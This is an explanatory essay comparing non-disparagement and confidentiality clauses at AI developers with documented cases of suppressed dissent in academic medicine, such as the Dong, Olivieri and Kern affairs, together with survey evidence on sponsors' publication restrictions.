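# Non-disparagement clauses and suppressed dissent at AI developers, compared with academic science

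## What do these contracts forbid, and what counts as suppressing dissent?

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids someone from criticising a company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. These clauses have long been routine in American severance agreements. They have drawn particular attention at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish safety claims (statements that a model, a test or a procedure is safe enough), and the staff who ran the tests are often best placed to judge them. If those staff have promised not to criticise the company, outsiders lose one of the few ways they have to check its claims.

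Academic science has a much longer record of suppressed dissent. Companies have sued scientists, employers have dismissed them, and sponsors have refused them access to their own data, often after a finding threatened someone's income or standing. A few sociologists and lawyers have studied these cases since about 1980. Their work provides terms for describing the AI cases and might help predict how they unfold, though the predictions may fail because an AI developer is a private company with trade secrets to protect and no tradition of tenure.

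### One employee and one safety test

Suppose an AI developer reports that its new model refused 98 per cent of requests for help with making a biological weapon. An engineer on the testing team thinks the figure is misleading. Anyone who reads the report closely can see that the testers sent each request once and never rephrased it after a refusal. Only insiders know about a second, unpublished run in which the testers rephrased refused requests and the refusal rate fell to 60 per cent.

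A confidentiality agreement forbids a person to disclose non-public information, whether or not it is critical of the company. It would stop the engineer from mentioning the second run, even if that run had gone well. She could still write that a test without rephrasing shows readers very little, because that argument relies only on the public report.

A non-disparagement clause would stop her from making that argument, even if her criticism is true, because it makes the company look bad. A company can already sue over damaging falsehoods under defamation law, so the clause mostly adds control over true statements and honest opinions. Someone bound by both terms can share neither the evidence nor the opinion.

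Publication review is an employer's or sponsor's right to inspect, delay, change or block research before it appears. If the engineer writes a paper that repeats the test with rephrasing, her managers can hold it for months, ask her to cut the comparison with the 98 per cent, or refuse permission to publish. They can do this without accusing her of leaking or disloyalty. Whether the right also covers a blog post or an interview depends on the employer's wording.

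Academic science has close counterparts. Kuehn (2004), in *Suppression of Environmental Science*, describes the case of David Kern, a doctor who worked for a Rhode Island hospital and Brown University. While advising a factory in the mid-1990s, Kern found that some of its staff had a rare lung disease. The company asked him not to submit a conference abstract about it. It cited an agreement he had signed a year before his investigation began, which protected trade secrets in its manufacturing process. Kuehn also describes James Zahn, a US Department of Agriculture researcher who found antibiotic-resistant bacteria in the air coming from hog barns. His supervisors repeatedly kept him from publishing or presenting the finding.

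Real contracts often combine confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The law firm Littler reproduces a severance agreement from an American hospital, McLaren Macomb, under which departing staff promised never to disclose material "of a confidential, privileged, or proprietary nature" and never to make statements "which could disparage or harm the image of Employer". Because of the word "could", a remark might break the promise without doing any harm. The National Labor Relations Board, a US labour regulator, ruled both terms unlawful in that case, so they are examples of wording, not a guide to what an employer may demand today. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Employers Should Review Common Severance Agreement Terms Due to New NLRB Decision*, the Board objected partly because the clause had no time limit, did not define disparagement, and protected the hospital's affiliates and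 their directors as well as the hospital. The National Law Review adds that staff could reveal the agreement's terms only to a spouse or a professional adviser, so they could not easily explain their silence to anyone else.

### When people sign, and why equity matters

Some employees accept these terms on the day they are hired, when they have nothing to criticise yet and so have little idea what they are giving up. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that UK staff at the company have contracts that bar them for life from criticising it publicly. Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new recruits.

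By the time an employee leaves, both sides know much more. The employer typically offers severance pay in exchange for the employee's silence and agreement not to sue. A settlement is similar, except that a dispute has already begun. Confidentiality is so common in settlements that Martin (2014), in *Dissent in science*, singles out a man who refused it. Jeff Schmidt had been an editor at *Physics Today* for 19 years when the magazine fired him in 2000, immediately after he published a book attacking the way professions train and subordinate their members. Hundreds of physicists signed a petition supporting him. He won compensation and insisted on dropping what Martin calls the "usual confidentiality clause", which is one reason the case can be discussed publicly.

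Staff at young technology companies receive part of their pay as shares, or as units that pay out like shares, and earn them gradually over years of work. The part they have already earned is called vested equity. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and that people accept lower starting salaries to get it. Unlike an employer that offers severance in exchange for silence, one that demands silence by threatening vested equity offers nothing beyond pay the person has already earned. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reports that OpenAI's exit agreement made this threat, although the company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

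Equity also shifts the trouble and expense of enforcement from the company to the former employee. To enforce an ordinary clause, a company must take the former employee to court, where the criticism will be repeated in public. If the company holds the equity, it can refuse to pay, and the former employee has to find a lawyer. The threat of losing equity may therefore work even when a judge would refuse to enforce the clause.

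None of this proves that a silent employee has something damaging to tell. When a group of OpenAI whistleblowers came forward in 2024 with few specific allegations, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed to the agreements they had signed as one possible explanation. Another is that they had little more to report, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

### What Martin and Delborne mean by suppression

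Suppression of dissent means acting to silence or penalise a person for a view or finding, by means other than fair criticism. The idea owes most to Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist. His leaflet *Suppression of Dissent* (2012) describes direct suppression in two steps. First, a person says or does something that a powerful group, usually a government, an industry or a profession, sees as a threat. Then somebody acts to stop or punish that person, by blocking a promotion, withdrawing a grant, spreading rumours, suing, or dismissing them.

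Indirect suppression can occur without an attack on anyone, when powerful groups control jobs and education and people whose ideas do not fit never get the chance to pursue them. If managers move the engineer to another team because she complained about the 98 per cent, that is direct suppression. If the company never funds tests with rephrased requests, and never hires people who would want to run them, that may be indirect suppression, but it may equally be a defensible budget choice. This ambiguity makes indirect suppression much harder to identify.

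Martin treats self-censorship separately. People who fear for their jobs keep quiet, so nobody has to act against them. Other writers call this silence from fear of punishment a chilling effect.

A non-disparagement clause fits this scheme awkwardly. Direct suppression begins with an act of dissent, but a clause signed on the first day of work comes before any dissent exists. Such a clause belongs with the chilling effect until the company invokes it, when it becomes a tool of direct suppression. A clause presented to someone who has already complained is closer to direct suppression from the start. Martin (1996) writes in *Critics of pesticides* that the most common ways of inhibiting dissent are aimed at potential dissenters, and that studies of whistleblowing tend to miss them. The engineer who thinks a test is bad may not be a whistleblower in the usual narrow sense, which is someone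 who reports illegal or improper conduct to somebody who can act on it.

Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, uses "impedance" to mean efforts to reduce the credibility of a claim that challenges a dominant idea, or of the scientist making it. Scientists face it when colleagues notice their claim but are not persuaded. Much impedance is healthy. For example, most people would say doctors were right to fight the claim that condoms do nothing against HIV. Suppression is the extreme form, in which the resistance breaks the scientific community's own norms. It can target ideas, data, individual scientists or a whole field. Delborne's examples include a sponsor refusing access to data that cast doubt on its product's safety, and someone offering a scientist rewards not to publish, which is similar to a severance payment made in exchange for silence.

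Delborne reserves the word "dissent" for scientists' efforts to restore their credibility after a challenge they made meets resistance, while Martin uses it for the challenge itself. Martin's usage suits employees better, because an engineer who raises a concern and drops it at the first rebuke has still dissented.

The definitions also differ on motive. Kuehn quotes an epidemiologists' society that defines suppression as obstructing research for reasons other than concern for scientific validity, so applying the definition requires knowing the obstructor's motive. Martin advises assuming that the people responsible sincerely believe the dissenter is incompetent. If he is right, a definition that depends on motive will excuse many of the worst cases, and it is safer to look at what people did.

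### Telling suppression from ordinary rejection

Employers often dismiss people for good reasons, and journals reject bad papers, so neither act is necessarily suppression. Martin concedes that nobody can ever be absolutely sure suppression has taken place, but he offers indicators of it.

The first test of whether a response suppresses dissent is whether it uses fair means. A critic can fairly dispute a finding by writing to the scientist or a journal, but writing to her boss or funder to question her right to speak puts pressure on her without addressing her argument. In the running example, the developer could publish the second run and explain why the first was the better measure. Cutting off the engineer's access to the test results would not address the engineer's argument.

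Martin's best-known indicator is the double standard test, which compares how the employer treated other people with similar records. Kuehn's article describes the case of Omar Shafey, an epidemiologist at the Florida Department of Health who refused to alter a report recommending that the state stop spraying the pesticide malathion from the air. The department audited his travel records and fired him after finding a possible overcharge of $12.50 and an allegedly inappropriate e-mail, a standard that would get most people fired if every employer applied it to everyone.

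Timing also matters, but it is weak evidence on its own. Punishment often follows soon after a person speaks out, but someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work may speak out for that reason. The dismissal would then come after the person spoke out without being caused by it.

Martin observes that those who act against a dissenter almost always cite poor performance or some other personal fault, so a stated reason doesn't settle whether they are suppressing dissent. The reason counts for more if the employer recorded it before the dissent and can document it independently. Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist at Mobil, warned managers in Japan in 1989 that their petrol contained too much benzene. Mobil fired him immediately on his return to the United States, accusing him of using company staff and supplies for his wife's publishing business. A jury found the grounds pretextual, and Mehlman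 recovered about $7 million. OpenAI gave "breach of trust" as its reason for firing three safety researchers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but that alone cannot show whether the reason was genuine or a pretext.

Sometimes the indicators conflict. Melvin Reuber, a pathologist at a US government cancer centre, found evidence that malathion might cause cancer. His director had rated him outstanding in 1980. In March 1981, after a California agriculture official complained about the effect of Reuber's work on the state's pesticide programme, the same director reprimanded him harshly. The timing and the sudden reversal suggest suppression. But the director also found that Reuber had published papers under the centre's name without its internal review, and Reuber admitted skipping review of the malathion work because he expected hostility.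 So the rule existed, and he probably broke it. The most useful evidence would be how the centre treated other scientists who skipped review, but Martin's account does not establish this.

A dissenter can pass every one of these tests and still be wrong, because they concern how people treated her, not the evidence for her claim. Delborne's example is parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers. Two sociologists found in the 1970s that its researchers faced double standards when they sought publication and funding, but that finding is not evidence that telepathy exists. Delborne adds that it may be rational to demand stronger evidence for claims that would overturn much accepted knowledge. The dissenter is also not always the weaker party. Martin notes that the fossil fuel industry backs the scientists who dissent on climate change.

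The engineer could be wrong, perhaps because a software fault spoiled the second run and made the 60 per cent figure meaningless. If the company explains this to her, it has rejected her view fairly, even if she remains unconvinced. If it fires her on a pretext, it has suppressed a critic, though a mistaken one, and outsiders are still worse off because they cannot tell her from a critic who was right.

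### What it would mean for one setting to predict the other

It is easy to find an AI case that resembles an academic one, so a resemblance found afterwards is weak evidence. A prediction here means a pattern that somebody states from the academic record before checking it against AI cases, including the ones that do not fit. Many of the AI cases are already in the past, so the prediction only has to come before the check.

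One of the regularities Martin describes is that attacks on dissenters usually come from their own superiors. Academics who speak out, for example, face more trouble from university administrations than from outsiders. If the same pattern holds at AI developers, managers and company lawyers should do most of the punishing. A run of cases in which investors or governments led the attack would be evidence against this.

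The check needs cases that drew no publicity as well as those that did. Martin grants that only some people who speak out are attacked, and in 1996 he acknowledged that nobody had done a controlled, systematic study of whether the well-known pesticide cases were typical. A list of dismissed employees cannot show how often dissent leads to dismissal, because it leaves out the engineers who criticised a test and kept their jobs, who rarely make the news. Confidential settlements have the opposite effect, making reprisals look rarer by hiding people who did suffer.

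A prediction can also fit too many outcomes to be testable. Martin describes how suppression sometimes backfires, as when General Motors put the car-safety critic Ralph Nader under surveillance and lost credibility once this became public. If both silence and public uproar count as confirming the theory, no case could refute it. Anyone who expects suppression to backfire therefore has to say beforehand when it should, for instance when the critic has documents and a journalist willing to print them.

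Managers punish critics in banks and police forces too, so finding that an AI developer does the same would show little about whether it resembles science in particular. Stronger evidence would be a pattern that depends on something AI developers and academic science share but most workplaces lack, such as an employer's control over the data anyone would need to check its claims. A developer that gave its critics the raw test results and let them publish would then be a counterexample, and would have to be counted with the other cases.

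## How have dissenting academics been silenced or denied data?

Some of the best-documented cases come from medicine, because companies pay for much of its research and because journals and inquiries have since examined the contracts and letters. In each of the three main cases below, a company applied the first pressure, and a university or hospital then had to decide how far to back its own researcher. In two of the cases, the company was also a donor or likely donor to the institution.

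### Betty Dong and the thyroid tablets

People whose thyroid gland makes too little hormone take levothyroxine, a synthetic replacement. In the United States, the brand Synthroid had 70 to 90 per cent of a market worth $600 million a year, according to the U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Synthroid Marketing Litigation* (2000). Cheaper versions existed, but nobody had run a good trial of whether they were bioequivalent to Synthroid, meaning that they delivered the same amount of hormone to the blood at the same rate.

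In 1987 Flint Laboratories, the maker of Synthroid, wanted to show that its thyroid tablets were better than competing ones. It approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had reported a year earlier that the hormone content of thyroid tablets varied widely and had recommended two brands, including Synthroid. Rennie (1997) writes in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, that both sides expected Synthroid to win. The company paid $250,000 for Dong's study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997).

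The contract Dong signed in May 1988 classed her data as confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The University of California prohibited such vetoes. It allowed sponsors 30 days to comment, and 60 more if they wanted to apply for a patent. But it did not require a central review of research contracts until 1993. Dong took the clause for routine wording, with some reason. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer group, UCSF was routinely approving very similar contracts, and the university's lawyer at the time said the clause would not stop her publishing and that the university would defend her if trouble arose.

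Dong's team gave about two dozen patients four preparations, two brands and two generics, in random order, each for at least six weeks. Neither the main investigators nor the statisticians knew which tablet was which. By the end of 1990 the team had found that all four were bioequivalent. They calculated that switching patients to the cheaper tablets could save $356 million a year.

Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. Its staff had visited about three times a year during the trial and raised only small problems. Now they listed scores of defects, including failures to carry out procedures the agreed protocol had never required. They complained to the chancellor, all the vice-chancellors and several heads of department. UCSF investigated twice and found only minor, easily corrected faults. When it asked Boots for specific ethical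 charges it could investigate, Boots did not reply.

Dong sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994. The journal consulted five reviewers, some of whom had worked as consultants for Boots, and accepted it that November. It planned to print the paper on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it on 13 January. A new university lawyer had concluded that the contract overrode her right to publish, and had told her that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. UCSF feared the damages Boots might claim. Boots was then negotiating the sale of its drug business, which the German company BASF bought two months later for $1.4 billion. One of the authors said Boots had twice threatened to sue if Synthroid's sales suffered, but Boots denied it.

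Rennie thinks UCSF would have done better to ask a court for a declaratory judgment, in which a judge rules on what a contract means before anyone has broken it. UCSF could have argued that a company that hires a university rather than a commercial testing laboratory knows that the university's researchers have a duty to publish. UCSF apparently never even threatened to seek such a judgment.

With Dong's paper halted, the company published her data itself. In July 1995, Gilbert Mayor, the company researcher who had monitored her work, and his colleagues published a 16-page reanalysis in a new journal where he was an associate editor. They did not credit Dong's team, and they listed 18 "major study limitations". Their basic result agreed with hers, and they reached the opposite conclusion only after correcting for patients' baseline hormone levels. Dong's team considered this correction inappropriate,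 partly because it produced negative hormone values.

The company also hired private investigators. A spokeswoman said this was because the company suspected the researchers of leaking information to rivals (Sternberg, 1997, *Release of Study Ends Drug Fracas*). The investigators found no evidence of leaks.

Outsiders got the paper published. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. That November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now owned Synthroid, had broken the law in promoting the drug. The agency also noted that Knoll had Dong's results and had not disclosed them. Knoll dropped its objection later that month. JAMA published the paper in April 1997 with its content unchanged, more than six years after the team finished the study.

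Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, said he had "stopped a flawed study" that would have put millions of patients at risk. Knoll made the same case to the FDA, whose record of the meeting shows that the company had consulted outside reviewers. In 1997 Knoll apologised for blocking the paper but still rejected its conclusions. The criticism had some substance. Rennie concedes that individual patients' readings on one important long-term measure differed between tablets even though the averages were similar, which might matter to someone changing brands. JAMA printed Knoll's objections alongside the paper, a solution Boots could have proposed in 1995.

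Knoll later agreed to pay $87 million to consumers and about $46 million to insurers and other payers to settle claims over the delay, according to The Pink Sheet's *Knoll Synthroid*. It settled the claims of 37 state attorneys general for a further $48.1 million, according to The Pink Sheet's *Synthroid marketing settlement*. The settlements do not establish fault, but they total about $180 million, less than half of one year's Synthroid sales, so the delay may have been profitable even after Knoll paid them. Dong was still at UCSF when the paper appeared, and declined to comment.

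### Nancy Olivieri and the iron drug

People with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, need regular transfusions, which cause iron to build up in their organs. In the early 1990s, the standard drug for removing the iron, deferoxamine, was burdensome to take. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing a possible replacement called deferiprone.

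The fullest account of what followed is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), written by a three-member committee appointed by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). CAUT had been helping Olivieri for about ten months before the committee started work, so it was not a neutral party. According to CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, the committee members served unpaid and insisted on measures to protect their independence. Their report quotes the contracts and letters at length, so readers can check much of the reasoning.

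Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with the drug company Apotex in April 1993 for a trial comparing deferiprone with the standard drug. The contract required them to keep everything they learned secret during its term and for a year afterwards, and barred them from publishing anything without Apotex's written approval. The University of Toronto's policy expressly allowed a ban of that length. The hospital's research ethics board approved the trial's protocol, which contained no such ban, without reading the contract.

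A second contract, signed in October 1995, covered a longer-running study of patients already taking deferiprone, some since 1989. The contract had no confidentiality clause and replaced any earlier agreement about those patients.

In January 1995, during this longer study, Olivieri and her colleagues saw that iron levels in six of 21 patients had settled higher than expected. By early 1996 she had concluded that the drug was losing its effect in most of the group. Apotex disagreed and saw no need to tell the patients. The chair of the ethics board sided with Olivieri and directed her to revise the information given to participants.

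On 20 May 1996 she sent the revised forms to the board, with a copy to Apotex. The same day she sent the company the draft budget it had requested less than two weeks earlier for extending the comparison trial. Four days later Apotex ended both trials and demanded its drug back from the hospital pharmacy. In a voicemail, Michael Spino, a company vice-president, told her not to tell patients that the drug worked in only a minority of them. If she tried, he said, "you will be subject to legal action."

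Apotex argued that Olivieri had misread the data and would misinform patients. In June Spino wrote to another researcher on the project that the company "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". A panel of four experts that Apotex convened that July favoured its interpretation, although two of them later made public statements that cast doubt on this. The CAUT committee answered that an investigator with reasonable grounds for suspecting a risk has to tell the participants, even if she later proves to be wrong, because otherwise they cannot give informed consent to continue.

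In 1998, when it was applying for licences to sell deferiprone, Apotex gave regulators a different reason for ending the trials. It said Olivieri had violated the protocols and compromised the data. The committee took no position on whether she had committed serious violations, a question then before a European court, but it did not believe that violations were why Apotex ended the trials. Apotex had written that it detected the vast majority of the alleged violations after the trials ended, and in 1997 it had presented favourable results from the same data. Its explanation deserves little weight because it first appeared two years after the trials ended, when it had become commercially useful.

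The legal warnings mostly delayed Olivieri rather than silencing her. By late July 1996 she had told her patients and their doctors what she had found. She met the Canadian drug regulator on 14 August, the day another warning arrived, and presented her findings to American blood specialists in December. Before approaching the regulator, and again before publishing, she persuaded the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors, to cover her legal costs. Professors from Oxford and Harvard helped by explaining to her lawyer why publication was urgent.

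In February 1997 Olivieri identified a second possible danger, that the drug might worsen scarring of the liver. Apotex sent more warnings, and she followed her lawyers' advice to withdraw a paper from a conference in Malta. Koren had assured her that he accepted her first finding, but she then learned that he had co-authored papers for the same conference that called the drug effective and safe, so she resubmitted hers. An Apotex employee presented the papers Koren had co-authored.

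Apotex had no contractual basis for its threats over either finding, because both came from the longer study, whose contract had no confidentiality clause. Nobody seems to have noticed this at the time. Olivieri's lawyers never raised it, and the hospital did not get a written legal opinion until October 1997, and that opinion covered only the other contract. A law professor whom the committee consulted in 2000 thought the confidentiality clause in that other contract was void to the extent that it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a significant risk. The threats still worked because Olivieri would have had to pay for a lawsuit even if she won.

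The university's dean of medicine asked Apotex to "stop threatening" her and arranged for some patients to go on receiving the drug. Otherwise neither the university nor the hospital gave her effective help until early 1999. The university was meanwhile negotiating a donation from Apotex, and in spring 1998 the two agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. In 1999, at Apotex's request, the university's president wrote to the Canadian prime minister to oppose changes to drug patent rules. He later apologised. It is hard to know how much the money influenced the university's handling of the dispute, but the committee warned that administrators seeking a donation may struggle to stay objective about the donor's critics.

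In September 1998 the hospital circulated Apotex's allegations about the quality of Olivieri's work without first asking for her reply. On 6 January 1999 it removed her as director of its inherited blood disorders programme and told her and three colleagues who supported her not to discuss their concerns in public. The university's president then brokered an agreement, signed on 25 January, that restored her authority over patients and research and withdrew the gag orders. The hospital also promised to pay for her defence if Apotex sued her and the doctors' association would not cover her.

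Some of the hospital's hostility had a separate cause. Olivieri had been fighting a plan to move sickle cell patients to regional hospitals, and by May 1996 some administrators already regarded her as a demanding subordinate. That dispute reached a crisis just before they removed her, so her removal can't count simply as punishment for what she said about deferiprone.

Two inquiries reached opposite conclusions about Olivieri's conduct. The hospital appointed Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba to review the affair. Olivieri and her supporters objected to his appointment and to how the hospital had set up the review, and refused to take part. In December 1998 Naimark faulted her for not reporting the liver risk to the ethics board. The CAUT committee rejected this finding because Apotex had ended the trials by then and the board no longer had authority over the patients' treatment,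 but it criticised Olivieri for signing a restrictive contract.

The committee blamed Naimark's error partly on testimony from Koren. Around the time of that review, Koren had begun sending journalists and colleagues anonymous letters that disparaged Olivieri and her supporters. He denied sending them until DNA evidence identified him. The university and the hospital disciplined him in April 2000, and two weeks later the hospital referred its own allegations against Olivieri to the doctors' licensing body.

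By the time the committee reported, Olivieri was suing Apotex for libel and the company had countersued. She was also challenging a restricted European licence for deferiprone that Apotex had obtained in 1999. The university had already announced a ban on contract terms that could stop clinical researchers disclosing risks. In *The deferiprone controversy*, subtitled "time to move on", Naylor (2002) wrote as dean of medicine that the university was making steady progress on the committee's recommendations.

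### David Kern and the textile workers

David Kern, the Rhode Island doctor, had signed a factory's trade-secret agreement rather than a research contract like Dong's or Olivieri's. In 1994 another doctor sent him a textile worker with a puzzling lung complaint. Kern asked to see the plant, where a company called Microfibres made flock, the short nylon fibres that give some upholstery its velvety surface. The company had him sign the agreement, which also covered the materials it used, before letting him in.

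More than a year later, a second worker from the same plant arrived with lung disease, and the company asked for Kern's help. Microfibres also asked the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government agency, to investigate. Washko, Burkhart and Piacitelli, who worked on that investigation, write that the company made the request in February 1996 at the urging of a local occupational physician. The request makes it unlikely that the company intended to conceal the problem from the start.

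Kern's team interviewed 165 current and former workers and used X-rays, breathing tests and biopsies. In 1996 they found eight cases of a previously unknown disease, later called flock worker's lung. According to CAUT's *Brown University Protects Company, Fires Researcher*, Microfibres threatened legal action when Kern showed it a report he planned to present at a medical conference. He offered to delay publication and delete some material if the company would cooperate fully with the investigation. It refused, and he stopped working for it.

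Kern's employer, Memorial Hospital, which was affiliated with Brown University, then told him not to submit his findings, because he had offended the company and had signed the agreement. He replied that a promise to protect manufacturing secrets had little if any bearing on a disease. He also pointed out that Microfibres gave money to the hospital and that members of its owner's family sat on the hospital's corporation.

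Kern appealed to his dean at Brown, who set up a committee. According to CAUT, the committee found that his academic freedom had been violated but described the company's motive as merely "to avoid bad publicity and to protect its economic position". The university said it had to take a "risk-averse stance" in such matters.

Kern presented his findings anyway, on 21 May 1997. The same day, Brown University (1997) declared "full and unequivocal support" for his academic freedom in a statement. Brown also defended the company, which it said was making a good-faith effort to find and fix the problem, had hired another occupational physician to continue Kern's work, and was still cooperating with the federal agency. Brown described Kern as a hospital employee and promised clearer guidelines for faculty in that position.

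A week later, the presidents of both the hospital and the university told Kern by letter that his five-year contract would not be renewed when it ended in June 1999. CAUT does not report a reason from either institution, so the main evidence of retaliation is the timing. That evidence is stronger than usual because both presidents wrote within days of the talk, two years before the contract was due to end.

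The medical evidence supported Kern. *Flock Worker's Lung* (Kern, 1998) described the disease in the Annals of Internal Medicine, and by the middle of that year doctors had diagnosed lung disease of this type in ten of the plant's employees. Gordon Gee, a later president of Brown, called the university's commitment to academic freedom "absolute and unwavering" but saw no productive way to reopen the case.

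### Legal cover and control of the evidence

The three universities had different rules. California prohibited sponsors' vetoes, Toronto allowed them for a year, and Brown declared that all faculty had a right to publish. None of these rules settled what happened once a lawsuit seemed likely. It mattered more whether someone would pay for the researcher's defence. Dong withdrew a paper that was in proof after UCSF refused to defend her, Olivieri went to the regulator and then published once she had legal cover, and Kern lost his job after speaking without his employer's backing.

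UCSF behaved differently in a later dispute. In 2000 a company tried to stop James Kahn, a UCSF AIDS researcher, and colleagues at Harvard, Brown and Cornell from submitting the results of a large trial for publication. The trial tested HIV-1 Immunogen, a drug that doctors hoped would strengthen patients' immune systems. UCSF publicly took Kahn's side in *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000). The university may have learned from the embarrassment over Dong, but one case is not enough to show that its practice changed.

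Dong, Olivieri and Kern also had the advantage of having examined the patients or run the tests themselves. The companies could threaten them for publishing their findings but could not keep them from making those findings. A sponsor that holds the only copy of the data can withhold it and does not need to threaten anyone. Olivieri faced a version of this problem in 1998, when Apotex sent regulators allegations against her work. Neither Apotex nor the regulators showed her the allegations, and she obtained the details only through court proceedings in Europe.

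Apotex also controlled the drug, which gave it more lasting power over the evidence than its legal warnings did. When it ended the Toronto trials, 59 of the 66 patients in the comparison trial dropped out of the research. The seven who remained, in Montreal, were far too few to show how deferiprone compared with the standard treatment. The company's own expert panel urged it to restart the trials so that doctors could learn which patients benefited and why, but Apotex refused. Olivieri eventually published her findings, but the data that the rest of the trial would have produced were never collected.

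## How common is suppression in science, and what pattern does it show?

Dong, Olivieri and Kern became well known because people outside their institutions took up their cases. Three such examples cannot show how often sponsors and employers try to silence scientists, or how often they succeed. To find out, researchers have read the documents that govern clinical trials and asked scientists about their own experiences.

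### What trial documents allow sponsors to do

An ethics committee has to approve a clinical trial's protocol, or written plan, before the trial starts. Many protocols state who owns the data and who may publish them. Reviewing a batch of protocols can therefore show how common restrictions are, even if no researcher complains.

*Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 protocols that Danish committees approved in 1994 and 1995. The team used Danish protocols because it could not get access to British ones, according to The BMJ. In 22 of the 44 trials, the sponsor either owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 protocols contained other constraints. For example, a sponsor could delay a paper by demanding new analyses when its own analysis disagreed with the researchers', or by making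 them wait for a patent. None of the published trial reports mentioned these constraints. The team found similar ones in 44 protocols from 2004.

Some of the sponsors' rights applied while the trials were still running. In 16 of the older trials the sponsor could see the results as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time and for any reason. Stopping a trial early can prevent evidence from being collected, as it did in Toronto.

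Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied a much larger set of 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of the 456 (86 per cent) gave the company a right to reject papers or at least to review them. The team counted vetoes together with rights to comment because the protocols were ambiguously worded, so the figure does not show how many companies held a veto. A right to comment may be harmless, and the University of California allowed it while forbidding the kind of veto that Dong signed.

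Readers who relied on the journal articles would have badly underestimated the sponsors' control. For 268 published trials, the same team compared the agreement in the protocol with the article, and 197 of the articles did not report the agreement. In another comparison, 25 articles suggested that the researchers had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions.

Newer trial documents show similar restrictions. In *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021), Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 trials that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. Publication was constrained in 29 of the 32 trials fully sponsored by industry, but in only one of the ten partly sponsored by it. The sponsor owned the data in 20 trials and the investigators in six, while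 the documents for the other 16 were unclear. In nearly a third of the trials, investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments on their papers. The team had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so it cannot release its detailed data for others to check.

These studies count rights, which a company may hold for years without using. An unused veto might have no effect, or it might lead researchers to drop an awkward result before anyone objects, and the documents cannot show which.

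### What scientists report

The best survey of how often sponsors use such rights comes from Australia. *An end to suppressing public health information* (Holman, 2008) summarises the survey, in which Yazahmeidi and Holman collected answers from 302 public health academics at 17 universities in 2006. *Suppression clauses in university health research* (Kypri, 2015) reports that the sample was random and that 46 per cent responded. Sixty-four respondents (21 per cent) said that a government agency had suppressed their own work during the previous five and a half years. Most often the agency had toned down the results, or had delayed or prohibited publication. In about half the cases, the researchers believed the agency objected because their work exposed failings in health services.

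The agencies had this power because they supplied the data or paid for the research, and set conditions on releasing the results. Sometimes their own employees belonged to the research team and could not speak freely. In 87 per cent of instances the agency succeeded, leaving the public uninformed or with a false impression. Dong and Olivieri both published in the end, so their cases may not be typical. Journalists and inquiries are much less likely to learn of cases in which silencing worked.

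Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues (2020) surveyed 220 Australian ecologists and conservation specialists for *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences*. They compared those at universities (88), in government (79) and in what they call industry (47). They asked, among other things, whether an employer had unduly modified the respondent's work, meaning changed its substance in a way that hid or played down environmental harm.

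| Share of respondents who said that | University | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| their employer had unduly modified their work | 5% | 34% | 30% |
| they had been forbidden to communicate publicly about their research | 9% | 52% | 38% |
| limits on public communication were excessive | 16% | 61% | 34% |
| these limits had reduced their job satisfaction | 22% | 56% | 36% |

The large gap between universities and the other employers is what we would expect if academic freedom protects scientists, but university scientists may also be less involved in the decisions that governments and developers want to protect from criticism. The industry group consisted mostly of environmental consultants and NGO staff, so it provides little evidence about large technology companies.

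Many respondents accepted the limits. Seventy-three per cent of industry staff and 47 per cent of government staff thought their employer's written policies were reasonable. Some government employees argued that an agency needs a consistent message, or that the public might mistake a personal opinion for the agency's. If a survey counted every restriction as suppression, it would count these people as suppressed even though they support the rule.

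The ecologists volunteered after seeing advertisements from their professional society, and people with a grievance had more reason to take part. Driscoll and colleagues warn against using their figures to infer what share of all ecologists have faced constraints. The differences between workplaces could also be distorted if aggrieved government scientists were especially keen to answer.

In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers from 208 published trials rather than recruiting volunteers. The trials tested programmes targeting diet, exercise, sexual health or substance use. The survey asked about seven kinds of pressure from funders, such as requests to leave out unfavourable findings or to delay a report until after an election. Researchers from 104 trials replied. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one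 kind of pressure.

The team then calculated how far off the resulting 18 per cent could be. If none of the authors who did not reply had faced pressure, the true figure would be 18 out of 208, or 9 per cent. If all of them had, it would be 122 out of 208, or 59 per cent. The same calculation gives roughly 10 to 64 per cent for the Australian public health survey. Neither extreme is likely, but a response rate of about half leaves the estimates very uncertain.

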